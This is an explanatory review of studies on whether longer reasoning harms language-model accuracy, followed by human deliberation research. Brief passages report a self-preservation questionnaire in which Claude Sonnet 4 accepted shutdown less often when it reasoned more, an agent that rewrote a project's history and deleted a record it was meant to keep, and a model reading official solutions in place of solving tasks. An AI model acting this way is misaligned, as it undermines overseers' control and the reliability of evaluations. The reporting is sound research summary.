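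A reader of *Inverse scaling in test time compute*, the online post that presented these results, raised this objection to the controlled design. The objection applies to the natural design but not to the controlled one, where each average includes every answer written under the same instruction, whatever its length.

On *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss models wrote more on the questions they got wrong, but they scored better overall when set to reason for longer. Length alone can therefore mislead readers about whether longer reasoning makes answers worse.

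### Counting two things

In the simplest task, a model has to count two objects. For example, it might be told that you have a cat and a dog, and that there is a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams, then asked how many animals you have. The answer is always 2. Gema and colleagues wrote 2,500 such questions, each with one to five distracting statements.

In the controlled design, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time without reasoning but only 85–90% when it reasoned at length. The other two Claude models also got worse. OpenAI's models stayed close to perfect, and the two Qwen models did better with a little reasoning than with none.

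DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell most sharply, but only in the natural design. With five distractors, its shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%. When the prompt set the budget, its accuracy showed no clear trend. R1's long answers may therefore have resulted mainly from confusion. The evidence that extra reasoning did harm is much stronger for Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy fell in both designs.

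A second version replaced the numerical statements with code snippets. In the controlled design, Opus 4's accuracy fell from near-perfect to about 80%. OpenAI's models improved with more reasoning but remained less accurate than Opus 4, even after its decline.

The chains of thought suggest how the distraction works. They often started with the irrelevant details, turned to the simple answer, and then returned to the details. The models also tried to use everything in the prompt, which makes sense when most of the information matters. Good's argument requires that an agent be able to fall back on the answer it would have given at once. A model that starts reasoning straight away can't easily do this, because it has no separate record of that answer.

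The distractors lowered accuracy much only when they looked like something to calculate with. When Gema and colleagues tried statements about philosophy, cognitive biases and the behaviour of AI models, including a claim that 90% of models agree that there are four items, accuracy fell by no more than about two percentage points.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to eleven existing sets of test questions. Misleading material written for each question lowered the average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 77.8 to 48.0. As the distractors became more similar to the question, models wrote more and answered less accurately. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer reasoning, so having more to read doesn't by itself explain why the models wrote more.

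Lee and colleagues also report that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy when distractors were present. But as in the natural design, a tempting distractor could have caused both the extra reasoning and the error. They also found that a small Qwen model, tested on Gema and colleagues' counting questions, gave much more weight to the distracting words when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is evidence that distraction explains the errors, but not that a shorter chain of thought would have prevented them.

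### Trivial questions that look like famous puzzles

In another set of 812 questions, Gema and colleagues made counting tasks resemble well-known paradoxes. One question gives a 50.7% chance that at least two of the *n* people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but the wording recalls the birthday paradox, the surprising fact that a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday.

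Models often identified a problem's resemblance to a familiar one and then applied the memorized solution. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate as their reasoning budgets grew.

Adding distractors to these questions tended to improve accuracy, particularly for OpenAI's o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra material made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, so the model focused more on the actual question. The improvement is good evidence that familiar wording caused some of the errors. However, o3's accuracy hardly changed with reasoning length in the natural design. A model can apply the wrong remembered solution whether its chain of thought is short or long.

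### Predicting a student's grade

In the third task, Gema and colleagues tested models on real data from 500 students. The models read a description of each student's habits, including hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level, and predicted a grade between 0 and 10. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the true grades (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

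When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades without reasoning, it relied mainly on study time. As its reasoning budget grew, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which made its predictions less accurate. Sleep and stress could plausibly affect grades, so a long chain of thought can easily include a convincing argument for each, but the model had no data on how much either mattered among these students.

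Gema and colleagues then put the habits and grades of 8 or 16 other students in the prompt. Predictions improved for every model, and longer reasoning stopped making them worse, except for o3-mini. The chains of thought suggest that the models looked for the most similar students among the examples and based their predictions on them. In the terms used earlier, the examples helped the models weigh each consideration by its reliability.

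Even without examples, the results varied by model. Qwen3-32B predicted better with a larger reasoning budget, and several models showed no clear trend. In the natural design, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse.

### Logic puzzles

The last task consisted of 200 logic puzzles, with grids from 5×5 to 8×8, of the kind that asks who lives in which house given clues such as each person's job or pet. Gema and colleagues estimate that an efficient solution to the largest takes about 6,400 tokens, well within the 16,000-token limit.

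In the natural design, longer answers were less accurate for all nine models. The controlled results were much weaker, and Gema and colleagues describe them inconsistently. In the main text, they report that DeepSeek R1 got worse with larger reasoning budgets, but in the appendix they call its results flat or noisy. In the appendix, they also report that four models improved, including all three Claude models, and that the rest showed no clear trend.

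Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose how long to reason, but confusion explains the results at least as well. In the shortest answers, models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they tested one possibility after another and kept questioning earlier deductions. A model that makes an early mistake will run into contradictions, write more while trying to resolve them, and often fail. Larger reasoning budgets also raised accuracy for several models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if length itself were the problem.

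### How common is the decline?

The table shows how many of the nine models got clearly better or worse with longer reasoning, according to Gema and colleagues' descriptions. Their main text and appendix describe a few models differently, so some counts for the controlled design could be off by one.

| Task | Worse, controlled | Better, controlled | Worse, natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with numerical distractors | 3 | 2 | 7 |
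| Counting with code distractors | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Grades without examples | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Logic puzzles | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Total out of 36 | 12 | 10 | 20 |

In the design that can show cause, about as many combinations of model and task improved as declined, and the remaining 14 were flat or noisy. Nine of the 12 declines came from Claude models. Among the other six models, longer reasoning improved seven combinations and worsened three.

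Part of the harm may come from telling models to use their whole reasoning budget. In a third version of the prompt, Gema and colleagues told models they didn't need to use all of it. The Claude models still got worse at counting with numerical distractors, but Opus 4 lost less accuracy with code distractors, and both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lost less on the grades task.

Gema and colleagues also designed or selected these tasks to provoke failure, so the results don't show how often longer reasoning does harm in ordinary use. On four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, the three models they tested showed no marked decline, even on a set that includes irrelevant facts, though simpler ones than in the counting task. But the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on these problems, so the results don't rule out harm from much longer reasoning.

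They also tried nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Performance on these tasks mostly improved or stayed the same with more reasoning, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily hurt on tasks where larger models do worse.

Gema and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire about self-preservation. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with the most. This was the only consistent decline, and most trends on this questionnaire and 14 related ones were flat or noisy.

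### Interrupting a chain of thought

A third design avoids confounding by comparing earlier and later points in the same chain of thought. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) describes interrupting a model at several points and asking for an answer each time. If the model was right halfway through and wrong at the end, the second half of its reasoning did not help.

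Six downloadable models were 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points less accurate at the end of their reasoning than at their most accurate point. Most later steps had no effect, but those that did were more likely than early steps to lower accuracy.

Luck may account for some of the gap, because the best stopping point was chosen after the results were known. A user also wouldn't know that point in advance, and stopping every chain of thought early could lower accuracy overall.

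Longer reasoning can also fail because the model lacks a fact it needs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that on questions requiring detailed factual knowledge, longer reasoning did not improve answers and sometimes made them worse.

### What happens with newer models?

A search found no reruns of Gema and colleagues' tasks on models released in 2026, so it is unknown whether the latest Claude models still miscount two animals when they reason at length. Several studies have tested newer models on other tasks at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons. This resembles the controlled design, except that the models are not told to use up a reasoning budget.

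In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on maths, science questions, programming and computer tasks. The models often solved more problems in total at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. For example, a model called Inkling solved 16 more science questions overall at medium effort than at low effort, but it failed all four attempts at each of five questions that it had solved at low effort.

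One of the few overall declines was in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 76 of 89 computer tasks at high effort and 73 at the next higher setting. At the higher setting, it solved five tasks that it had failed at high effort and failed eight that it had solved. If the change in effort had made no difference, 13 changed results would split at least this unevenly 58% of the time, so this is very weak evidence of harm. The model attempted each task only once per setting, and a task that it solves half the time will go from success to failure in a quarter of such comparisons. In a smaller test with four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found that such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

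Individual failures can still show how extra effort might go wrong. In one task, a model passed at a lower effort setting when asked to clean up a software project's files. At its highest setting, it checked more, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to keep.

Extra effort can also look more useful than it is, because a model may use it to find the answer instead of solving the problem. On a set of programming problems, the project's history sometimes contained the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution on 16% of problems at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%.

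Among newer tests, *CaveBench* (2026) shows the clearest decline. Its models use images to work out what is happening inside a physical apparatus. On 200 six-step questions, raising the reasoning effort from low to high cut a Gemini model's correct answers from 31 (15.5%) to 16 (8%), a larger fall than chance would usually produce. The same change raised Sol's success rate from 59.5% to 74%. *CaveBench* suggests that a model that reasons more may notice more details in an image, misinterpret some of them, and base later steps on the mistakes. This would resemble the distraction in the counting task, but the experiment doesn't test the explanation.

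Other results range from large gains to no change:

- In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests the judgement of agents that run scientific experiments, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved less, and some other models, including the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not.
- In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a difficult visual test with 85 questions, GPT-5.5 went from 2 correct answers with no reasoning to 9 at extra-high effort, which cost nearly a hundred times as much, while Claude Fable 5 did no better at 31 times the cost.
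- *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) tested Kimi K3 at four effort levels and found that its success rate did not always rise with more reasoning.

Newer models thus still fail to benefit from extra reasoning on some tasks, but there are few well-supported cases of it making their answers worse. The Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, whereas Claude models accounted for most of the declines found in controlled experiments in 2025. The tasks differ too much to tell whether Anthropic has fixed the earlier problem.

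### Can training remove the effect?

In at least one case, training changed reasoning from harmful to helpful. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that answers multiple-choice questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. Before training, the model got 65.2% of 1,000 questions right when it reasoned first and 68.6% when it answered directly.

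The model was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries many answers and learns to produce those that earn a high reward. Correct answers earned the most. The model also earned rewards for reasoning that shared key words with the question and its final answer, and for phrases typical of orderly argument. Shorter reasoning earned more.

| Training | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
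| None | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| Rewards for correct answers and format only | 74.6% | 74.5% |
| All of Fan and colleagues' rewards | 77.1% | 73.7% |

The middle row is for a similar model that other researchers had trained. Rewarding correct answers alone apparently removed the harm, though reasoning then made almost no difference. With the additional rewards, reasoning helped by 3.4 points.

The gain may be slightly overstated, because Fan and colleagues chose the best of several limits on reasoning length using the same questions they measured the gain on. The best length was only about 35 to 40 tokens, and they tested nothing beyond about 250, so a model may still get distracted when it reasons for several thousand.

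This result is also hard to apply to Gema and colleagues' models. The audio model had little preparation for reasoning about sound, so it is unsurprising that practice helped. The models that miscounted two animals already had extensive training in reasoning, so their developers would need to train them to handle misleading information, and not just to reason.

Lee and colleagues tried this with smaller models. They added distractors to the training questions and rewarded models for picking out the useful information as well as for answering correctly. On questions with the most misleading distractors, one small Qwen model's average score rose from 24.6 to 31.5 with rewards for correct answers alone, and to 33.4 with both rewards. Having the model imitate examples of good answers, without rewards, lowered its score to 16.7. Training can therefore make a model less easily distracted, but these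 scores don't show whether longer reasoning still makes it more easily distracted.

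## Do reasoning models spoil easy problems by overthinking them?

Many of the questions in the previous section contained a trap, such as irrelevant numbers or wording borrowed from a famous puzzle. Reasoning models also write long chains of thought about easy questions without traps. Most of this extra reasoning is wasteful but leaves accuracy unchanged. Harmful overthinking, which lowers accuracy, happens less often than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggests.

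### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

Researchers asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, to add 2 and 3. It reached the answer within 39 tokens, then wrote 862 more, solving the problem another twelve times by methods that included counting objects, subtraction and Roman numerals. The example comes from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which tested QwQ and DeepSeek R1 on three sets of maths problems, from primary-school sums to high-school competitions.

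QwQ averaged 3.1 to 3.5 solutions per response, depending on the problem set, and R1 averaged 4.3 to 4.5. In more than 92% of the responses that contained the right answer, the first solution had it. Both models wrote more solutions for easier problems. On the competition set, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest.

The 92% figure doesn't measure harm, because it counts a response that starts right and ends wrong the same as one that stays right. A training experiment gives better evidence that the extra solutions were wasteful. After Chen and colleagues trained QwQ to prefer shorter responses, it used 48.6% fewer tokens on the competition problems while maintaining its accuracy.

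The waste is easier to see afterwards than at the time. A second solution also checks the first, which may be worthwhile when it isn't yet clear whether the first is right. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* reports that, across six more recent models, an average of 64% of reasoning tokens came after measured accuracy peaked, but that peak can be identified only in hindsight.

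### Scoring too much and too little reasoning together

A model that never reasoned would avoid this waste but fail many hard problems. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines both failings in one score. Its easy half has 1,460 questions, such as how many centimetres there are in a one-metre rod. A correct answer earns less credit the more reasoning tokens the model uses, and none at 1,000 tokens or more. The hard half has puzzles and competition maths, with no penalty for length. The overall score is a type of average that stays close to the lower of the two results.

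OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 33 models, with 71.1, and the best downloadable model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 68.3. These results date from October 2025, and a search found no scores for models released in 2026. Some of the models can answer with or without reasoning, which allows a direct comparison:

| Model | Accuracy on easy questions | Easy score after length penalty | Accuracy on hard questions | Overall score |
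|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 95.9% | 95.8 | 14.0% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 98.1% | 16.3 | 47.7% | 24.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning | 97.4% | 97.4 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 99.3% | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |

Reasoning sharply lowered Qwen3-8B's score on easy questions, but only because the score included a length penalty. Accuracy on those questions rose for Qwen3-8B, Claude Sonnet 4 and two other Qwen3 models, even though the general-knowledge questions left little room for improvement, since Aggarwal and colleagues had kept only those that another model answered correctly in all eight attempts. They also found individual questions on which a model reached the right answer and then abandoned it, but on average, reasoning about easy questions used many tokens and slightly improved accuracy.

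### Small puzzles

The best-known claim of harm comes from Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). *The Illusion of Thinking* compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3, a related model that doesn't write long chains of thought. It used four puzzles whose size could be varied. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

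The paper's abstract says that models without extended reasoning outperformed those with it on the smallest puzzles. The results section describes their performance more cautiously, as "comparable to, or even better".

One of the two comparisons behind this finding gives both kinds of model the same total number of tokens and counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose a direct answer takes 500 tokens and is right 80% of the time, while a reasoned answer takes 5,000 tokens and is right 95% of the time. With 5,000 tokens, the direct model gets ten attempts, and at least one will almost certainly succeed. It scores higher because it uses fewer tokens per attempt, even though each of its answers is less reliable.

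The other comparison measures plain accuracy, which is the right test for harm. But each model made only 25 attempts at each puzzle size, so a gap of one or two successes could easily be luck. Shojaee and colleagues also found that on Towers of Hanoi with up to four disks, the solutions Claude considered late in its reasoning tended to be wrong more often than the early ones. This shows that Claude kept exploring after it had solved the puzzle, but its final answer could still be right.

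*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the study mistook limits on output length for limits on reasoning, included puzzles that have no solution, and treated solution length as a measure of difficulty. The first two objections concern the study's more famous claim, that reasoning models fail completely on large puzzles. Output limits are much less of a concern on small puzzles, since a three-disk Tower of Hanoi takes seven moves to write out and a ten-disk one takes 1,023.

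The objection about difficulty does apply to small puzzles. Claude almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move river-crossing puzzle, so a small puzzle isn't necessarily easy. The finding about small puzzles mostly holds, but it shows only that reasoning used more computation and brought no clear benefit.

### Long answers or hard questions?

Much of the other evidence for harm compares long answers with short ones. The trouble is that models write more about questions they find hard. Suppose a model answers one easy question and one hard question many times, with these results:

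| Question | Reasoning tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 90% |
| Easy | 2,000 | 95% |
| Hard | 8,000 | 30% |
| Hard | 16,000 | 40% |

Doubling the reasoning helps on both questions. But if someone pools equal numbers of all four kinds of answer, ignoring which question each belongs to, the shorter half is right 92.5% of the time and the longer half only 35%. In the pool, accuracy seems to peak at 2,000 tokens. Limiting every answer to that length would save nothing on the easy question and would probably lose most of the correct answers to the hard one.

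Real pooled data often show lower accuracy among the longest answers. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to 500 competition maths problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek R1 was right 93.3% of the time in its best groups, the third and fourth shortest, but only 44.4% of the time in the longest. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, even the longest group was right 84.4% of the time, a few points below its peak. The paper interprets an unusually long chain from R1 as a sign that the model is struggling.

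Limits on length exaggerate the drop in accuracy among longer chains, because a chain that reaches the limit may have to stop before it has an answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured this in two small models derived from R1, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Accuracy fell by about nine percentage points for every 512 extra tokens. Among chains that ended on their own, it fell by only 2.4 points in one model and 1.1 in the other.

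### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing a model's shorter and longer attempts at the same question, as Gema and colleagues do in their natural design, controls for differences between questions. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that shorter reasoning chains were consistently more accurate on four sets of difficult problems. It recommends starting several chains at once and taking a vote among the first few to finish.

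As the previous section explained, confusion can still make an attempt both long and wrong. If short chains are usually the ones that went smoothly, the voting method may work by favoring them, even if cutting a long chain short would not have improved it.

Other comparisons of this kind found smaller differences. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), accuracy on easy questions stayed high at almost every length and dropped only slightly for unusually long chains. Length mattered more on questions the model solved only some of the time. Accuracy on those questions was highest near or just below the average length of a correct answer and lower for much shorter or longer chains. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) split each model's answers to the same question at the median length. The longer and shorter halves were about equally accurate on graduate-level science questions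 and software tasks.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares chains of thought that follow the same plan but spell it out at different lengths. In one Qwen3 model, longer chains were less accurate overall (the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25), but this relationship practically disappeared among chains with the same plan. So using more words for the same ideas seems harmless, though the comparison can't detect harm from further reasoning that leads a model to a worse plan.

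A long wrong answer may even be a sign of too little thought. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that models switched between ideas more often in wrong answers, abandoning promising ones too early. Each switch adds length, but such a model needs to spend more time on one idea.

### Making a model continue

Researchers can avoid the problem of confused attempts by setting the length of the reasoning themselves. A common method is to add the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to finish, to make it continue. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that this raised accuracy at first and then lowered it.

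Neither a question's difficulty nor a bad start can explain the decline, because every question gets the same treatment. But adding "Wait" also suggests that something is wrong with the answer, so a model prompted with it repeatedly may drop a correct answer that it would have kept if it had just continued checking. The decline is therefore good evidence that repeated prompting can do harm, but weaker evidence about reasoning that a model continues without being prompted. The experiment also covered only mid-sized models.

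Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, used the same method with budgets of up to 16,000 tokens. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% with 16,000. They also report that harmful changes of answer begin to outnumber helpful ones after about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and after 8,000 on hard ones.

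These figures are inconsistent. With 60 problems and one answer to each, accuracy can change only in steps of 1.7 points, so a fall of 0.9 points would be about half a problem. Zhou, Ling and colleagues count 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right beyond 12,000 tokens. That is a net loss of 55 correct answers, but at 55.8% accuracy the model had only about 33 correct answers. Their numbers are therefore poor evidence that easy problems suffer first.

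### Reading off the answer midway

Interrupting a chain of reasoning to ask for an answer, the third design in the previous section, can also show how often models reach a correct answer and then lose it. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) did this after every step. Qwen3 lost a correct answer on 22% of the science questions and 33% of the AIME problems, and the figures for InternS1 were similar.

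Some of these early answers may have been right by luck. The science questions offer four options, so a model that made ten independent guesses would have a 94% chance of picking the right one at least once. Caldarella and colleagues reply that on questions about images, models lost correct answers more often when there were no options, which we wouldn't expect if they were guessing. Luck also can't explain the AIME result, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

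But a model can mention the right number as one possibility before it has any good reason to prefer it. To get an answer, the researchers inserted the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", which push the model to commit to whatever it is considering. Counting only the problems that further reasoning spoiled also leaves out the ones it fixed. Reasoning to the end raised Qwen3's accuracy from 37.0% to 55.8% on the science questions and from 25.0% to 58.3% on the AIME problems.

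Zhou, Rong and Lin ran a more careful test. They asked a small model for its answer every 512 tokens and found 379 problems on which it had a correct answer within the first 2,048. Without looking at how the original reasoning chains ended, they went back to the first correct answer and let the model continue from there four times. It ended with the right answer 96.4% of the time, so continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. On 348 of the 379 problems, it kept the correct answer all four times. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points on the three harder levels, so it must have fallen by less than 3.6 on the two easiest.

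Even this overstates the harm to a user. Continuing from a correct answer can't improve it, but a user doesn't know which answers are correct, and continuing also corrects wrong ones.

Accuracy among the chains still running can change because some chains finish or because the others change their answers. Ordinary graphs of accuracy against length can mix up these two causes, so Zhou, Rong and Lin separated them to measure the overall effect. Suppose four chains are running and three currently have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the chains still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. The table shows how much each cause contributed to the change between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, in percentage points.

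| Model | Change in accuracy among running chains | Part due to changed answers | Part due to chains finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

Accuracy among the chains still running fell in four of the five models, but the answers improved in all five. The same happened on a harder set of problems. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, answers again improved on average, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a small decline.

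It is unclear why Caldarella and colleagues found so many more lost answers. Harder questions probably don't fully explain this, because Zhou, Rong and Lin counted only 3.8% on a problem set where the model got fewer than half right. More frequent checking catches more answers that are right only briefly, and the models also differed. The careful test covers only maths and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3.5 2B, the only 2026 model in the table, lost an early correct answer on 1.9% of problems. A search found no such counts for larger models released in 2026.

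### Why might long reasoning go wrong?

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises a theory by Yuyang Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, because every step can introduce an error. The best length depends on how hard the steps are and is shorter for more capable models.

A simplified version shows how this could work. Suppose a model splits a problem into *n* steps, and each step goes wrong with probability

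0.01 + (d/n)²

where *d* measures the problem's difficulty for that model. The 1% represents slips that can happen anywhere, and the second part represents the risk of trying to do too much in one step. The answer is right only if every step is.

| Steps | Correct when d = 1 | Correct when d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 10% |
| 10 | 82% | 35% |
| 20 | 78% | 52% |
| 30 | 72% | 55% |
| 40 | 65% | 53% |

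The best length is about 10 steps for the easier problem and 30 for the harder one. Using 30 steps on the easier problem would lower accuracy by ten points. Greater ability shortens the best length only if it mainly lets the model take larger steps safely, which lowers *d*. If the model instead improves by making fewer slips, extra steps become less risky and the best length grows.

This version assumes that a model never corrects its mistakes, but Zhou, Rong and Lin have evidence that it does. They took 90 chains that had reached a correct answer and inserted a sentence claiming that a particular wrong answer was right. When they asked for an answer immediately, the model was right only 32% of the time. When they let it continue, it was right 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as without the false claim.

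Models don't recover so reliably from every mistake. Caldarella and colleagues used a language model to classify 4,842 cases in which a model answering questions about images switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. The main causes were misread images and faulty logic, while calculation errors were less common. In one example, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then imagined a different gap in the wall and changed its answer to five.

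*The Deterministic Horizon* offers a rival explanation, that the errors come from a limit on how much earlier text a model can attend to rather than from the difficulty of the steps.

Another possibility is that longer reasoning makes answers more variable. *Does Thinking More always Help?* uses this to explain both the early gains from forced continuation and the later losses. Suppose the right answer is 10, but a model's answers are normally distributed around 8, and an answer counts as right if it rounds to 10. With a standard deviation of 1, the model is right 6% of the time. A standard deviation of 2 raises this to 12% because more answers happen to land on 10, even though the reasoning is no better. A standard deviation of 8 spreads the answers so widely that accuracy falls to 5%. If the answers already centre on 10, as they might on an easy question, any extra variation lowers accuracy.

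Hägele and colleagues compared at least 30 answers per question and found that longer answers to the same question were less consistent than shorter ones, but about as accurate. When the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets, the share of error due to inconsistency fell. This suggests that the inconsistency comes from whatever makes some attempts run long, such as a confusing start, rather than from the length itself.

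## Do people choose worse when they deliberate?

A researcher can stop a language model partway through its reasoning and ask for an answer. People are harder to interrupt, so most psychologists tell one group to think carefully, give another group something else to do, and compare their choices. There is some support for one famous claim from this research, that people who analyse why they like something end up with worse preferences. Another famous claim, that people make better complicated choices when a puzzle distracts them than when they think the choice over, has largely failed to hold up.

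### Strawberry jam and college courses

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, compared 49 college students' ratings of five strawberry jams with those of expert tasters. According to JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, the jams had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th among 45 brands rated by seven trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports*.

After tasting the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The other half, as a control, wrote about their choice of university major. The correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' was 0.55 for those who hadn't analysed the jams and 0.11 for those who had, according to *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract in The MIT Press Reader from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks.

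That is a large difference, but a ranking of five jams is a crude measure. A random ranking would have a correlation of 0.5 or more with the experts' ranking over a fifth of the time. The result therefore depends on averaging over about 25 students in each group.

In Wilson and Schooler's second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, others evaluated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Both kinds of introspection made the students' choices agree less with expert opinion.

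Wilson and Schooler explain the two effects differently. Analysing reasons can focus attention on features that are poor guides to quality. Someone who has to explain why she likes a jam may mention its chunkiness because that is easy to describe, then give it more weight than she did when she was just tasting. Claude Opus 4 did something similar when it predicted students' grades, relying more on sleep and stress the longer it reasoned.

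Evaluating many attributes can instead make the options seem more alike. Almost every course has good and bad points, so a student who considers all of these points may rate every course near the middle. The same course may still come first, but when the ratings are close, a passing mood can reverse the order.

### Is agreement with experts the right test?

Someone buying jam for herself should choose the one she will enjoy, whatever trained tasters think of it. If a student decides after reflection that he prefers the 32nd-ranked jam, he hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a change of attitude after thinking about reasons doesn't show that the thinking did harm, and that the new attitude might even be better informed.

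Their own experiment used a better test, because students judged their choices after living with them. Each student chose a poster to take home, some after analysing their reasons. Those students tended to choose a different kind of poster from the others, and they were less satisfied with it three weeks later.

Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, used another test that needs no experts, which is whether people's preferences are consistent. They report that deliberation makes them less so. If someone rates a painting highly on Monday and poorly on Tuesday, although neither the painting nor her taste has changed, at least one rating must be wrong. But consistent preferences can still be poor ones, as when a shopper always buys the jam with the prettiest label.

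Newell and Shanks raise other doubts about the jam study. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written, perhaps because they expected the researchers to check whether the two agreed. Most of them also tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have been explaining half-forgotten tastes. In an early version of the study, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and they agreed with the experts more closely. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but analysing a fresh taste may do less harm than analysing a memory.

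In Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's teaching version of the experiment, a second experimenter collects the ratings without knowing which students analysed the jams. This prevents the experimenter from nudging students towards the expected result, although students may still want to appear consistent. A classroom demonstration can't replace a large replication, and the jam effect has received far less scrutiny than the claim about distraction. Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making."

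### Four cars and four minutes of anagrams

The claim about distraction comes from the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues, who published their main experiments in 2004 and 2006. They argued that conscious thought can handle only a few pieces of information at once, while unconscious thought can combine many. They concluded that people facing a complicated choice should take in the facts, do something else for a while, and then decide. Researchers call the claimed benefit the unconscious thought advantage.

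*The unconscious thought advantage* (Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, 2012) describes the best-known experiment. Participants read 48 statements, one at a time, about four fictional cars. Each car had 12 features, such as good or poor fuel efficiency. The best car had nine good features, two had six, and the worst had three. One group then thought about the cars for four minutes without seeing the statements again, while the other group spent the four minutes solving anagrams. Then everyone chose a car.

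After the anagrams, 60% chose the best car, compared with 25% after deliberation, which is what random choice among four cars would give. But each group had only about 20 people, so 12 people chose the best car in one group and 5 in the other. If the anagrams had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 5% of the time.

The study also gave every feature equal weight, so having cupholders mattered as much as using little fuel. A participant who cared a lot about fuel could sensibly choose a car that the researchers counted as wrong. Newell and Shanks report that in later studies where participants rated how important each feature was to them, most chose the car that scored best under their own ratings, whether they had deliberated, done a puzzle or chosen immediately.

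### Attempts to repeat the result

Acker (2008), in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, repeated the car experiment with Australian students, who rated each car from 1 to 10. Those who deliberated rated the best car 2.6 points higher than the worst on average, compared with 2.0 points for those who rated the cars immediately and 1.2 for those who did a word-search puzzle first. This is the opposite of what Dijksterhuis's theory predicts, although the ratings varied too much for a firm conclusion.

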